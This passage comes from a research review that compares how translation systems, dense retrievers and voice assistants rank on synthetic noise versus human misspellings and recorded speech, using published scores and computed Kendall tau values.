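| Czech | Essays by non-native writers | 6,036 | 51% | about 1,000 |

Even language learners make errors in far fewer words than this. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (Náplava, Popel and colleagues, 2021) gives error rates for several collections of corrected Czech writing. The rate was 5.8% in essays by native-speaking pupils and 22.1% in essays by second-language learners, counting errors in grammar and punctuation as well as spelling.

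### One order in German, the reverse in Czech

The scores are in BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Belinkov and Bisk ran only charCNN on French in this comparison, so the systems can be ranked only in the other two languages.

| System | German, clean | German, key slips | German, misspellings | Czech, clean | Czech, key slips | Czech, misspellings |
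|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.79 | 6.40 | 14.02 | 25.99 | 7.13 | 10.20 |
| char2char | 29.97 | 2.96 | 12.68 | 25.71 | 2.88 | 11.42 |
| Nematus | 34.22 | 0.61 | 10.68 | 29.65 | 1.41 | 11.88 |

In German, charCNN ranks first and Nematus last on both synthetic keyboard typos and human misspellings, and the full rankings match, so tau is 1. In Czech, the keyboard typos produce the same ranking as in German, but the human misspellings reverse it, so tau is −1. In both languages, swapping letters or scrambling the middle letters of words produces the same ranking as the keyboard typos.

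Three systems are too few for either tau to be statistically significant. The Czech misspelling scores lie within 1.7 BLEU of each other, and Belinkov and Bisk give no margins of error. In *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020) resampled their own test sets and found that BLEU scores had a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 to 0.8. By comparison, the 0.46-point gap between Nematus and char2char is too small to mean much.

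The Czech reversal, if it is real, probably comes from Nematus's lead of nearly 4 points over the other two systems on clean Czech. The misspelling test leaves about half of the words intact, so that lead still helps Nematus's score, whereas the key-slip test damages every word and reduces its score almost to zero. Nematus has no such lead on clean German. Ranking the systems by robustness gap, which factors out the clean scores, fits this explanation. Tau stays at 1 for German and rises to 0.33 for Czech, where only charCNN and char2char swap places.

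The Czech errors also came from learners, who confused voiced and voiceless consonants (such as z and s), got capitals wrong and chose wrong inflections. None of these mistakes resembles hitting the wrong key. The three systems might have ranked differently on native speakers' errors, but nobody has tested them on those.

Key slips lowered the three systems' scores by an average of 29.7 BLEU points in German and 23.3 in Czech, compared with 20.5 and 16.0 for misspellings. The synthetic test therefore overstates the loss by a factor of about 1.5, while altering at least twice as many words. The factor would be larger if scores could fall further, but a system at 0.61 BLEU can hardly score lower. Misspellings also lowered the French score of Google Translate, which Belinkov and Bisk tested on misspellings only, from 43.3 to 16.7. Google's own spell checker recovered less than 5 of those points.

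### A system blind to letter order

A fourth system, meanChar, shows a clearer conflict than the Czech scores do. Belinkov and Bisk designed it to be immune to scrambling. It represents a word by the average of its letters, which doesn't depend on their order, so "noise" and "nosie" have the same representation. Its score on scrambled text therefore always equals its score on clean text.

| System | French, swaps | French, misspellings | German, swaps | German, misspellings |
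|---|---|---|---|---|
| meanChar | 34.26 | 12.58 | 27.53 | 9.41 |
| charCNN | 10.52 | 17.42 | 9.25 | 14.02 |

Among the four German systems, meanChar ranks first by 18 points on swaps but last on human misspellings, behind Nematus. These margins are much too large to be sampling error. With meanChar included, the German tau between swaps and misspellings is 0, and the tau between key slips and misspellings drops from 1 to 0.33. In Czech, meanChar translates poorly even on clean text, where it scores 3.73, so its rank there is uninformative.

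meanChar is impractical for real use because it scores about 7 to 8 points lower than charCNN on clean text. But it is an extreme example of how developers often build defences against the particular noise they can generate.

### Training on the noise in the test

The usual defence is to train on noisy text. Belinkov and Bisk retrained charCNN in nine ways, each with a different noise or mixture of noises, and tested every version on every type of noise. Treating these versions as separate systems gives nine to rank instead of the original three. The first row shows the version trained on clean text, for comparison.

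| Noise in training | French, key slips | French, misspellings | German, key slips | German, misspellings | Czech, key slips | Czech, misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.26 | 17.42 | 6.40 | 14.02 | 7.13 | 10.20 |
| Swap | 4.85 | 16.43 | 4.78 | 13.37 | 6.00 | 9.03 |
| Middle scramble | 6.20 | 18.22 | 5.08 | 14.43 | 6.34 | 9.54 |
| Full scramble | 3.11 | 16.63 | 3.00 | 14.47 | 3.70 | 8.10 |
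| Key slip | 38.88 | 16.86 | 33.28 | 13.88 | 22.80 | 10.16 |
| Misspellings | 6.61 | 36.00 | 4.80 | 34.59 | 6.71 | 21.64 |
| Full scramble and key slip | 38.22 | 18.71 | 31.23 | 15.59 | 19.48 | 8.72 |
| Full scramble and misspellings | 6.67 | 33.89 | 4.77 | 33.00 | 5.89 | 18.39 |
| Key slip and misspellings | 38.62 | 34.66 | 32.23 | 33.46 | 21.31 | 19.54 |
| All three | 35.25 | 31.77 | 29.81 | 31.60 | 19.25 | 18.38 |

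Training on key slips raises the French key-slip score by 30.6 points and lowers the score on human misspellings by 0.6. In German the changes are +26.9 and −0.1, and in Czech +15.7 and 0.0. A key-slip benchmark would therefore show a large gain in robustness, even though performance on human misspellings barely changes.

Counting pairs among the nine noise-trained versions gives these taus:

| Rankings compared | French | German | Czech |
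|---|---|---|---|
| Key-slip scores and misspelling scores | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Key-slip gaps and misspelling gaps | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Clean scores and misspelling scores | −0.56 | −0.61 | −0.72 |

With nine systems, tau would vary around zero by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.27, so the first row is indistinguishable from no relationship. The key-slip test at least doesn't rank the versions nearly backwards, as the clean test does because training on misspellings lowers accuracy on clean text (from 42.54 to 28.77 in French).

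These values depend a good deal on which nine training regimes Belinkov and Bisk chose. A version's key-slip score depends almost entirely on whether its training included key slips, and its misspelling score on whether its training included misspellings. Four versions were trained on key slips and four on misspellings, with two versions in both groups. That overlap alone pushes tau towards zero, and a different selection of versions would give a different tau. The five versions trained without misspellings are more informative, because their key-slip scores differ by 19 to 36 points, depending on the language, while their misspelling scores differ by only about 2.

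The high scores of the models trained on misspellings deserve the same suspicion. Belinkov and Bisk drew the training and test errors from the same list, and they acknowledge that some replacements occur in both. To check whether this made the test easier, they counted the test words that never occurred in training. The share of unseen words was about the same with misspellings as with clean text, while every type of synthetic noise raised it. This suggests that most of the misspellings had already appeared in training and that the model could learn them as extra vocabulary, though Belinkov and Bisk take the result as reassurance.

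Karpukhin and colleagues ran the stricter test, training on one part of the list and testing on the other. Training on real misspellings then helped no more than training on clean text. They don't print the scores, and they suggest that the misspellings were too uniform to teach the model anything general. So developers can inflate their scores on a benchmark of human misspellings by training on its list, just as they can by training on a benchmark's typo generator.

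The effect is not universal. *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (2021) tests how well dialogue systems work out what a user is asking for when the input contains noise such as abbreviations, odd capitals and misspellings. Training on the tested noise produced the best model on only 5 of 26 measures, and training on one kind of noise often helped with another. NoiseQA showed a milder version of this, with training on speech errors helping BERT handle typing errors. How much a synthetic score is inflated must depend on how similar the kinds of noise are.

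### Sorting the German errors by hand

Belinkov and Bisk sorted about 40 of the German misspellings by hand to see why synthetic training had failed. They classed 34% as phonetic, such as "Tud" for "Tut", and 32% as omissions, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren". The rest included wrong verb forms, swapped letters, insertions and spelling variants. They concluded that generating good synthetic errors will require knowledge of how a language sounds.

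The sample is tiny (34% is about 14 errors), and the categories describe why a person made each error, while a translation system receives only the misspelled text. Several of the phonetic examples are also single-letter deletions. "Trozdem" is missing the t before the z in "Trotzdem", and "gekrigt" is missing the e after the i in "gekriegt". A program that deleted letters at random would sometimes produce these words without any rules for German pronunciation. None of the four generators could produce them, because swaps, scrambles and key slips don't change the number of letters in a word.

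### Adding deletions and insertions

Karpukhin and colleagues added the two missing edits. They trained a newer kind of translation system, a transformer with a character-based front end, on the same TED talks. During training, each word had a 10% chance of each of four edits (a deletion, an insertion, a substitution or a swap) and a 60% chance of staying unchanged. They then tested the system at several misspelling rates, using misspellings from the same sources as Belinkov and Bisk. The table combines results from the two versions of their paper. Misspellings lowered BLEU, and the last column shows the share of that loss that noisy training recovered.

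| Language | Words misspelled | Trained on clean text | Trained on synthetic noise | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 | |
| German | 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 | 15% |
| German | 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 | 54% |
| German | 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 | 50% |
| French | 0% | 39.61 | 39.94 | |
| French | 3.3% | 37.34 | 38.49 | 51% |
| French | 13.5% | 30.48 | 34.07 | 39% |
| French | 53.7% | 11.48 | 19.43 | 28% |
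| Czech | 0% | 27.48 | 27.09 | |
| Czech | 1.6% | 26.63 | 26.51 | none |
| Czech | 6.1% | 24.31 | 24.91 | 19% |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.64 | 18.91 | 21% |

At the two higher rates, noisy training recovers between a fifth and a half of the loss and lowers scores on clean text by less than a point. At the lowest rates, which are closest to ordinary writing, there is little loss to recover, and scores rise by 0.2 points in German and 1.2 in French and fall slightly in Czech. On Reddit posts, noisy training raises scores by half a point in one translation direction and lowers them by the same amount in the other.

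Karpukhin and colleagues then varied the edits, using German with the maximum rate of misspelling:

| Edit | Score when it is the only edit | Change from clean training (12.49) | Score when it is the only edit missing | Change from all four (23.34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | +4.90 | 14.96 | −8.38 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | +2.51 | 18.81 | −4.53 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | −0.50 | 20.23 | −3.11 |
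| Swap | 14.04 | +1.55 | 23.07 | −0.27 |

Deletion helps the most by a wide margin. Without it, the other three edits together reach 14.96, no better than insertions alone. In the first version of the paper, Karpukhin and colleagues conjecture that deletions and insertions change the distances between letters, which forces the system to rely less on each letter being in its usual place.

Substitution is harder to interpret because it does slight harm alone but adds 3 points in the mixture. The single-edit versions had noise in 10% of their training words, compared with 40% for the full mixture, so some of the mixture's advantage may come from the amount of noise rather than its variety.

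They also found that a single edit could have produced 66% of the real misspellings in German, 36% in French and 55% in Czech. German had the most overlap and the best recovery, but Czech had more overlap than French and less recovery. Substitutions make up most of the Czech overlap and 42% of all Czech errors. A learner's substitution of z for s is predictable, but a program that picks letters at random will rarely produce it.

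The Czech result fits that explanation. Náplava and colleagues estimated how often each kind of error occurs in corrected Czech writing and trained a Czech–English system on text with errors generated at those frequencies. They tested it on 2,223 sentences that users had typed into a translation website, a rare set of natural errors with corrected versions. Training on the generated errors raised BLEU from 43.3 to 47.0. The clean-trained system scored 50.9 on the corrected sentences, so noisy training recovered about half of the loss, compared with a fifth for Karpukhin and colleagues. However, the two studies used different systems, training data and errors, and Náplava and colleagues found in their other experiments that the amount of noise mattered more than the mix of error types.

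### How both papers can be right

Belinkov and Bisk found that training on synthetic errors did not help models translate human misspellings, while Karpukhin and colleagues found that it helped a lot. Their results are quite close where the experiments overlap. Training on key slips, a kind of substitution, lowered the score on German misspellings by 0.1 points in the first paper, and training on random substitutions lowered it by 0.5 in the second. Training on swaps hurt slightly in one paper and helped slightly in the other. The large gains Karpukhin and colleagues reported came from training on deletions and insertions, which Belinkov and Bisk did not try.

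The training recipes also differed. Belinkov and Bisk made one fixed noisy copy of the training text for each type of noise, and their key-slip copy had an error in every word. Karpukhin and colleagues left most words clean and generated new errors on each pass through the text, so the system trained on the same word both spelled correctly and with many different errors. They didn't test Belinkov and Bisk's recipe with deletions added, so the two papers don't establish how much of the improvement came from the recipe. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024) still describes the value of synthetic training against natural errors as an open question.

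The choice of edits can decide whether a synthetic benchmark ranks systems the way human misspellings do. Karpukhin and colleagues did not test on synthetic noise, so their scores can't be used to calculate tau. But their noise-trained system would almost certainly have beaten the clean-trained one on a test with random deletions and insertions, and that is the correct ranking for heavily misspelled text. On Belinkov and Bisk's key-slip test, the charCNN trained on key slips leads by up to 30 points, but that lead doesn't indicate how the systems rank on human misspellings.

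### Twelve systems on the same misspellings

Wang, Zhang and Xing (2020), in *Word Shape Matters*, provide the largest comparison on these misspelling lists. They proposed feeding a translation system pictures of the printed letters, on the theory that people read by shape. They trained six systems with ordinary letter codes and six with pictures. In each set, one system was trained on clean text, four on one kind of edit each, and one on all four kinds. They then tested all twelve on the misspellings and on a synthetic test that averages over the kinds of edit.

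They also tested systems at double and triple the training error rate, to avoid rewarding them merely for having trained on the tested noise. At the training rate, their French system trained on insertions scored 51.7, compared with 51.5 for the clean-trained one. When the rate doubled, it scored 39.7, compared with 46.4.

Wang and colleagues don't compare the synthetic and misspelling rankings. Counted from their scores, with the synthetic test at the training rate, the taus are:

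| Rankings compared | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic scores and misspelling scores | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Clean scores and misspelling scores | 0.61 | −0.33 | 0.09 |

Only the German synthetic test predicts how systems rank on human misspellings better than chance. In French, the test on clean text predicts that ranking far better than the synthetic test does. The two French systems trained on clean text rank first and fifth of twelve on synthetic noise but take the last two places on misspellings.

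Some scores look odd, though. The ordinary clean-trained system reaches 57.4 BLEU on clean French, where Karpukhin and colleagues got 39.6 from the same kind of system on the same benchmark. One picture-based system improves by 8 points when the amount of noise doubles. Training on substitutions alone raises the misspelling scores in all three languages, by 19 points in French, which doesn't fit Karpukhin and colleagues' German result. These oddities make the exact taus hard to trust, even though twelve systems would normally be better evidence than three.

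Niu and colleagues also found a weak relationship, using systems that had not been trained on artificial typos. They compared three ways of splitting words into fragments. When 10% of words contained a random edit, the three methods had the same order of robustness in all eight translation directions. On text written by users, no method was consistently better. From English to French, the methods' scores on this text were in the reverse order of their scores on synthetic typos and the same order as on clean news text, although the differences were within sampling error. Niu and colleagues suggest that their training data, some of it collected from the web, may already have contained the common human misspellings, in which case a method that helps with unfamiliar letter sequences would have little to improve.

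## Passage search with generated and real query errors

Synthetic edits did not reliably predict how translation systems rank on human misspellings, but the evidence from search is more favourable. Several groups have tested the same search models on generated typos and on typos from a real search log, and the models ranked in almost the same order on both.

### How a typo misleads a search model

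Passage search means finding, among millions of short texts, the ones that answer a query. Older search engines look for passages that contain the query's words. A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn each query and passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training moves a query's vector towards the vectors of passages that answer it and away from the others. The system computes the passage vectors in advance, so at search time it only encodes the query and finds the passages whose vectors match it best.

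One typo can greatly change a query's vector, because BERT splits most misspelled words into several tokens. In *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, Zhuang and Zuccon (2022) found that a single typo usually changed two or three tokens in queries that averaged seven. Search results got worse as more tokens changed.

They proposed two remedies. The first replaces BERT with CharacterBERT, which builds one vector per word from its letters, so a misspelled word still enters the network as a single unit. The second is a training method called self-teaching, which adds a typo to a training query, has the model score the same candidate passages for the clean and misspelled versions, and penalises any difference between the two sets of scores.

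### MS MARCO and DL-Typo

The synthetic test uses MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of 8.8 million passages with queries from Bing. Its development set has 6,980 queries. A program picks one word in each query, skipping very short words and common ones such as "the", and makes one random edit. It may insert, delete or substitute a character, swap two characters, or replace a character with one from a neighbouring key. Researchers usually generate ten misspelled versions of every query and average the results.

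Zhuang and Zuccon built DL-Typo to check such results against real errors. They took 60 misspelled AOL search queries from an existing collection in which annotators had corrected the spelling. The corrections provide the clean versions that real errors usually lack. They then ran both versions of each query through seven retrievers, pooled the top ten passages from every run, and judged each pooled passage, about 64 per query, on a four-level relevance scale.

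The two tests use different scores. The usual score for MS MARCO is MRR@10, which is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, averaged over the queries. A query with no relevant passage in the top ten scores zero. The main score for DL-Typo is nDCG@10, which accounts for the relevance and rank of each of the top ten passages. DL-Typo results usually also include MRR without the cut-off at ten.

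### Ten systems in nearly one order

*Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues, 2023) has the best table for comparing the two rankings. It covers BERT and CharacterBERT, each trained in five ways. Plain training uses only clean queries, and typo training adds generated typos. The contrastive method, from *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022), also pulls the vector of a misspelled query towards that of its clean version and away from those of other queries. The last two are self-teaching and the paper's own method, dual self-teaching, which applies self-teaching in both directions, ranking passages for a query and queries for a passage.

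| System | MS MARCO, clean (MRR@10) | MS MARCO, generated typos (MRR@10) | DL-Typo, corrected (nDCG@10) | DL-Typo, real typos (nDCG@10) | DL-Typo, real typos (MRR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, plain | .331 | .143 | .682 | .276 | .431 |
| BERT, typo training | .334 | .227 | .682 | .398 | .530 |
| BERT, contrastive | .335 | .234 | .668 | .387 | .536 |
| BERT, self-teaching | .333 | .237 | .677 | .392 | .525 |
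| BERT, dual self-teaching | .336 | .260 | .673 | .432 | .558 |
| CharacterBERT, plain | .321 | .162 | .643 | .268 | .376 |
| CharacterBERT, typo training | .326 | .258 | .631 | .414 | .578 |
| CharacterBERT, contrastive | .330 | .263 | .677 | .466 | .635 |
| CharacterBERT, self-teaching | .332 | .274 | .650 | .469 | .619 |
| CharacterBERT, dual self-teaching | .332 | .288 | .673 | .529 | .742 |

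Tasawong and colleagues do not report rank correlations. Counting pairs in their scores gives these taus:

| Rankings compared | Tau |
|---|---|
| Generated typos and real typos (nDCG@10) | 0.87 |
| Generated typos and real typos (MRR) | 0.78 |
| Robustness gaps, MRR@10 on MS MARCO and nDCG@10 on DL-Typo | 0.91 |
| Clean MS MARCO and real typos (nDCG@10) | 0.13 |
| Corrected DL-Typo and real typos (nDCG@10) | −0.05 |

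The first three values are far higher than chance would produce with ten systems, and clean scores don't explain them. All ten systems score between .321 and .336 on clean MS MARCO queries, and their order there is almost unrelated to their order on real typos. Scores on the corrected versions of the same 60 queries don't predict that order either. In passage search, then, the synthetic test provides information that no clean test does, which was rarely true in translation.

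Three of the 45 pairs of systems change order between generated typos and real typos when the real typos are scored by nDCG@10. One pair is the two plain models, and the other two are typo-trained BERT with contrastive BERT and typo-trained BERT with self-taught BERT. The scores within each pair differ by at most .019 on the generated typos and .011 on the real ones. When the real typos are scored by MRR instead, five pairs change order, and of those only the two plain models differ by more than .02 in MRR.

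Differences that small are well within the noise. Zhuang and Zuccon had trained six of the same ten combinations a year earlier. Their self-taught BERT scored .433 on the real typos, while Tasawong and colleagues' version scored .392. On the generated typos, the two versions were .009 apart. Dual self-teaching's .034 lead over the next best BERT system was not statistically significant on the 60 queries with real typos, but the top CharacterBERT system's .014 lead over the second was significant on MS MARCO.

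### Real typos of the generator's own kinds

The two tests agree partly because Zhuang and Zuccon chose real queries whose errors fit their generator's categories. People made the errors in DL-Typo's 60 queries, but Zhuang and Zuccon set the mix of errors instead of drawing at random from the log's misspellings. They chose 15 queries with an inserted letter, 15 with a deleted letter, 15 with two neighbouring letters swapped and 15 with a substituted letter, including three neighbouring-key slips. A query that someone had spelled by ear, with several letters wrong, fits none of these categories.

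In NoiseQA and the early translation tests, by contrast, the synthetic and human errors differed in rate and mix, and they reduced performance by different amounts. DL-Typo is therefore good evidence that, for edits of the same kinds, whether a program or a person made them has little effect on the ranking. It is weaker evidence about the unfiltered queries that a search engine receives. Its queries are also old, since AOL users typed them around 2006, before smartphone keyboards and autocorrection were common.

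The choice of systems also makes the two tests more likely to agree. Eight of the ten systems trained on typos from the same generator that produced the MS MARCO test. The other two did not, so any test sensitive to typos would rank them last. Leaving them out makes little difference, as tau among the remaining eight is still 0.86 with nDCG@10 and 0.71 with MRR. Among the four typo-trained BERT systems, tau is only 0.33, because three of them have almost the same scores. The scores of the four CharacterBERT systems are further apart, and both tests rank these systems identically by nDCG@10.

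Training on the generator's output somewhat inflates the synthetic scores. The next table gives the average share of their clean MRR that the systems lose on each test.

| Systems | Loss on generated typos | Loss on real typos |
|---|---|---|
| Two plain systems | 53% | 53% |
| Eight trained on generated typos | 23% | 29% |

The plain systems lose the same share on both tests, so the generated typos estimate their loss well. For systems trained on those typos, the generated test understates the remaining loss by about a fifth. This distortion is much smaller than the inflation in the translation tests, probably because the training typos here include insertions and deletions and belong to the same categories as the real ones.

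Both losses apply to queries with typos, but a search engine also receives correctly spelled ones. Zhuang and Zuccon mixed misspelled and corrected DL-Typo queries to estimate how common typos must be before a robust model performs better overall. Self-taught CharacterBERT overtook plain BERT once 8% of the queries had typos, and its lead became statistically significant at about 30%.

### The same comparison in earlier and later work

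Zhuang and Zuccon's own results cover nine systems: the six they trained, the word-matching method BM25, and two dense retrievers with more elaborate training, ANCE and TCT-ColBERTv2. The nine systems rank in the same order by MRR@10 on generated typos as by nDCG@10 on real ones, so tau is 1. The tau between scores on clean MS MARCO queries and scores on real typos is 0.29.

The perfect tau slightly overstates how well the synthetic test agrees with DL-Typo, because DL-Typo lacks many judgements for two of the nine systems. ANCE and TCT-ColBERTv2 were not among the seven retrievers that supplied passages for judging, and 20% to 30% of the passages in their top ten have no judgement. Evaluators normally count such passages as irrelevant. TCT-ColBERTv2 is the best of the nine on clean MS MARCO queries but scores below all six of Zhuang and Zuccon's dense retrievers on the corrected DL-Typo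 queries, which suggests that the missing judgements lowered its score considerably. With complete judgements, both ANCE and TCT-ColBERTv2 might overtake some of the typo-trained systems. Among the other seven systems alone, tau is also 1, which would happen by chance only once in 5,040 times.

Missing judgements would also distort the robustness gaps. Over the nine systems, the gaps have a tau of 0.72, and four of the five pairs that disagree include ANCE. Its gap on DL-Typo looks small because its score on the corrected queries is already low. Without ANCE, tau is 0.93.

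The agreement holds in a later set of retrievers, too. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning*, changed the training so that a model learns from many misspelled versions of a query at once. They tested seven BERT systems, some with this change and some without:

| System | MS MARCO, generated typos (MRR@10) | DL-Typo, real typos (nDCG@10) |
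|---|---|---|
| Plain | .140 | .264 |
| Dual learning | .140 | .269 |
| Contrastive | .170 | .284 |
| Contrastive, many versions | .178 | .290 |
| Dual learning, many versions | .213 | .347 |
| Dual self-teaching | .259 | .412 |
| Dual self-teaching, many versions | .261 | .426 |

No pair of systems changes order between the generated and real typos. The first two systems tie on the generated typos, which lowers tau-b to 0.98. The clean MS MARCO scores have a tau-b of 0.49 with the real-typo scores, so the synthetic test again matches the real-typo ranking much more closely than the clean scores do. The studies are not independent, since they all use the same 60 queries and closely related models. They show that the agreement holds when other people retrain the models, but not whether it would hold for a different sample of real typos.

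More recent work mostly omits real typos. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Typos Correction Training Against Misspellings from Text-to-Text Transformers*, trained a retriever to correct spelling as well as to search. They tested it on generated typos and on a set they describe as manually validated, in which a program also produced the errors and people only checked them.

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, tested eight dense retrievers, six of them built on large language models, with the generator that Zhuang and Zuccon used. On MS MARCO, the older model Contriever lost about 42% of its nDCG@10. Three general-purpose retrievers based on language models (Qwen3, Linq and GTE) lost 6% to 12%, while DIVER and ReasonEmbed, which their developers had tuned for queries that need reasoning, lost about 27%. On questions from Google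 users the differences were much smaller, with Contriever losing about 24%. The generator changes one word per query whatever its length, which Li and colleagues suggest does more damage to short queries. Their 30 datasets don't include DL-Typo. These models would be worth testing on it, because their robustness may come from training on misspelled web text, whereas the earlier systems got theirs from the generator.

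### Spelling correction before the search

One result suggests that the origin of a system's robustness does matter. Many search engines correct a query's spelling before searching. Zhuang and Zuccon compared self-taught CharacterBERT with plain BERT that received queries already corrected by a spell checker. They tested two spell checkers, an open-source rule-based one and Microsoft's commercial one for Bing.

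| System | MS MARCO, clean | MS MARCO, generated typos | Loss | DL-Typo, corrected | DL-Typo, real typos | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker and plain BERT | .276 | .231 | 16% | .700 | .475 | 32% |
| Self-taught CharacterBERT | .325 | .263 | 19% | .706 | .473 | 33% |
| Bing checker and plain BERT | .324 | .303 | 6% | .719 | .716 | 0.4% |

*(MS MARCO scores are MRR@10 and DL-Typo scores are nDCG@10.)*

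The Bing checker ranks first on both tests. With it, the score on generated typos stays 6% below the clean score, while the score on real typos almost matches it. The other two systems lose a larger share of the clean score on real typos than on generated ones. Microsoft built its checker partly from search engine usage records, which presumably contain many human misspellings, but few people would type a random letter in the middle of a word. A synthetic test can therefore understate the robustness of a system that learned from human errors, and it overstates the robustness of systems trained on typos from the same generator.

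Self-taught CharacterBERT also loses its lead over the rule-based checker on real typos by nDCG@10, though not by MRR. A developer would therefore have a clear basis for choosing between the two on MS MARCO, but on DL-Typo the choice depends on the metric.

### Spoken queries

In voice search, the retriever receives a speech recogniser's transcript of the query, including any errors. NoiseQA had shown that transcripts of human speech harm reading comprehension more than transcripts of a computer voice do. Sidiropoulos, Vakulenko and Kanoulas (2022) made the same comparison for the search step in *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval*, using 700 questions that people had asked Google. A Google computer voice with an American accent read the questions, and four people each recorded a different share of them. The recogniser wav2vec 2.0 transcribed both sets of recordings.

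The test compared three dense retrievers that differed only in their training. The score is answer recall at 5, the percentage of questions for which the correct answer appears in the top five passages. The clean scores are for the full set of questions because the paper doesn't report them for the 700 questions alone.

| Training | Clean text, full set | Computer voice | Human voices |
|---|---|---|---|
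| Clean questions only | 66.3 | 38.9 | 16.6 |
| With generated typos | 67.5 | 46.9 | 24.8 |
| With computer-voice transcripts | 66.7 | 55.4 | 30.0 |

The three systems rank in the same order on both kinds of speech, including when the score counts the top 20 or the top 100 passages. Because an order of only three systems is weak evidence, the size of the improvements is more informative. Typo training adds 8.0 points on the computer voice and 8.2 on human voices. Training on computer-voice transcripts adds 16.5 points on the computer voice and 13.3 on human voices, so most of its benefit carries over, but part is specific to the computer voice.

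The synthetic test predicts the scores themselves much less accurately. The plain retriever finds the answer for 38.9% of the questions when a computer voice reads them aloud and for 16.6% when people do. Anyone who tested a voice product only with the computer voice would expect it to work more than twice as often as it does for these speakers.

How far that result generalises depends on the readers' accents. The four readers were non-native English speakers from French, Greek, Indian and Russian backgrounds. Sidiropoulos and colleagues chose them because voice assistants don't support most languages, so many people have to use them in a second language. The comparison therefore changes both the speaker, from a computer to a person, and the accent, from American to foreign. The recogniser got 39.6% of the words wrong for the human readers. For the computer voice, the rate was 20.7% on the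 full set.

A further experiment with accented computer voices helps separate the effect of accent from other differences between computer and human speech. The retriever trained on American computer speech scored 54.8 on the full set with an American voice, 53.5 with an Australian one and 46.4 with an Indian one. The drop from the American to the Indian voice is about a third of the 25.4 points that the same retriever loses between the computer voice and the human readers. The word error rate was also lower for the Indian computer voice (24.8%) than for the Indian reader (44.0%). Most of the loss with human readers may come from something other than accent, such as microphones or pace, or the computer's Indian accent may be milder than a real speaker's.

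HeySQuAD suggests that accent explains the 22-point difference. Its readers were native speakers, and their recordings lowered scores by only 2 to 4.5 points more than a computer voice did. HeySQuAD used a different task and a different recogniser, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they make it unlikely that the difference comes simply from using human speech instead of a computer voice.

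Typo training helps with speech because many of wav2vec 2.0's errors resemble misspellings. Its most common errors are words split in the wrong place and rare words, especially names, spelled as they sound. Some errors produce a different real word, as when a question about Reading football club becomes one about "retting football club". Generated typos rarely do this, so training on them includes few such errors.

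Sidiropoulos and colleagues also tested five systems on MS MARCO queries read by the computer voice. MRR@10 was .070 for BM25, .121 for the plain retriever, .130 for the typo-trained one, .164 for Zhuang and Zuccon's self-taught CharacterBERT and .184 for the one trained on speech transcripts. A typo test would have identified the self-taught model as a good choice among those with no speech training, but it could not have shown the value of speech data. On the Google questions, adding 4,000 computer-voice transcripts to the training data raised answer recall to 48.7, already above the 46.7 from typo training. Newer recognisers make fewer errors and probably fewer odd spellings, so typo training may now help less with speech than it did in 2022.

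### Voice assistants

Current voice assistants often process audio directly, without a separate transcript. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to comparing many assistants on both computer-generated and human speech. It gave ten assistants 636 open-ended requests in a computer voice and 200 others recorded by a varied group of volunteers on their own devices. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. Eight of the assistants also received the requests as text.

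| Assistant | Computer-voice set, as text | Computer-voice set, spoken | Human-voice set, as text | Human-voice set, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper and GPT-4o | 4.83 | 4.80 | 4.63 | 4.47 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | | 4.78 | | 4.49 |
| Whisper and Llama 3.1 | 4.69 | 4.53 | 4.38 | 4.04 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 4.11 | 3.74 | 3.77 | 3.43 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 4.39 | 3.70 | 4.32 | 3.46 |
| DiVA | 4.68 | 3.67 | 4.29 | 3.54 |
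| VITA | 4.00 | 3.38 | 3.88 | 2.15 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 2.65 | 2.32 | 2.86 | 2.18 |
| Moshi | | 2.01 | | 1.60 |
| Mini-Omni | 2.34 | 1.95 | 2.55 | 2.02 |

The tau between the two spoken columns is 0.73. This agreement is hard to attribute to the computer voice, because the assistants differ so much in general ability. Among the eight assistants with text scores, the tau between the two spoken sets is 0.71, while text scores on the human-voice set predict its spoken scores slightly better, with a tau of 0.79. The tau-b between the two sets is 0.62 when the eight are ranked by how much they lose from text to speech.

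VITA is the clearest exception. Speech lowers its score by 0.62 points on the computer-voice set and by 1.73 on the human-voice set, where its loss is the largest of any model. The two sets contain different requests, but VITA does about equally well on both as text, so the recordings are the likelier cause of the gap. A test with only a computer voice would not have revealed the problem.

Chen and colleagues defend their use of a computer voice by showing that the assistants rank similarly across several speech generators. *Spoken question answering for visual queries* (2025) goes further and infers from the similar results of two generators that using synthetic speech probably has little effect. That doesn't follow, because computer voices can resemble one another and still differ from human voices, as they did in NoiseQA.

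Newer benchmarks tend to use either generated or recorded speech. *Voxtral* (2025), which introduces a speech model, converts text benchmarks to audio with a speech generator and encourages others to adopt the converted versions as standard tests. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) instead contains 452 unscripted conversations, on the grounds that people speaking freely hesitate, correct themselves aloud and get interrupted, which doesn't happen when a computer reads out a written prompt. *MultiVox* (2025) uses requests recorded by professional actors. Ten listeners rated the naturalness of 100 samples at 4.5 out of 5 for the actors and at 3.3 and 2.1 for two speech generators, but those samples were chosen for their tone of voice, which is hard for generators to imitate.

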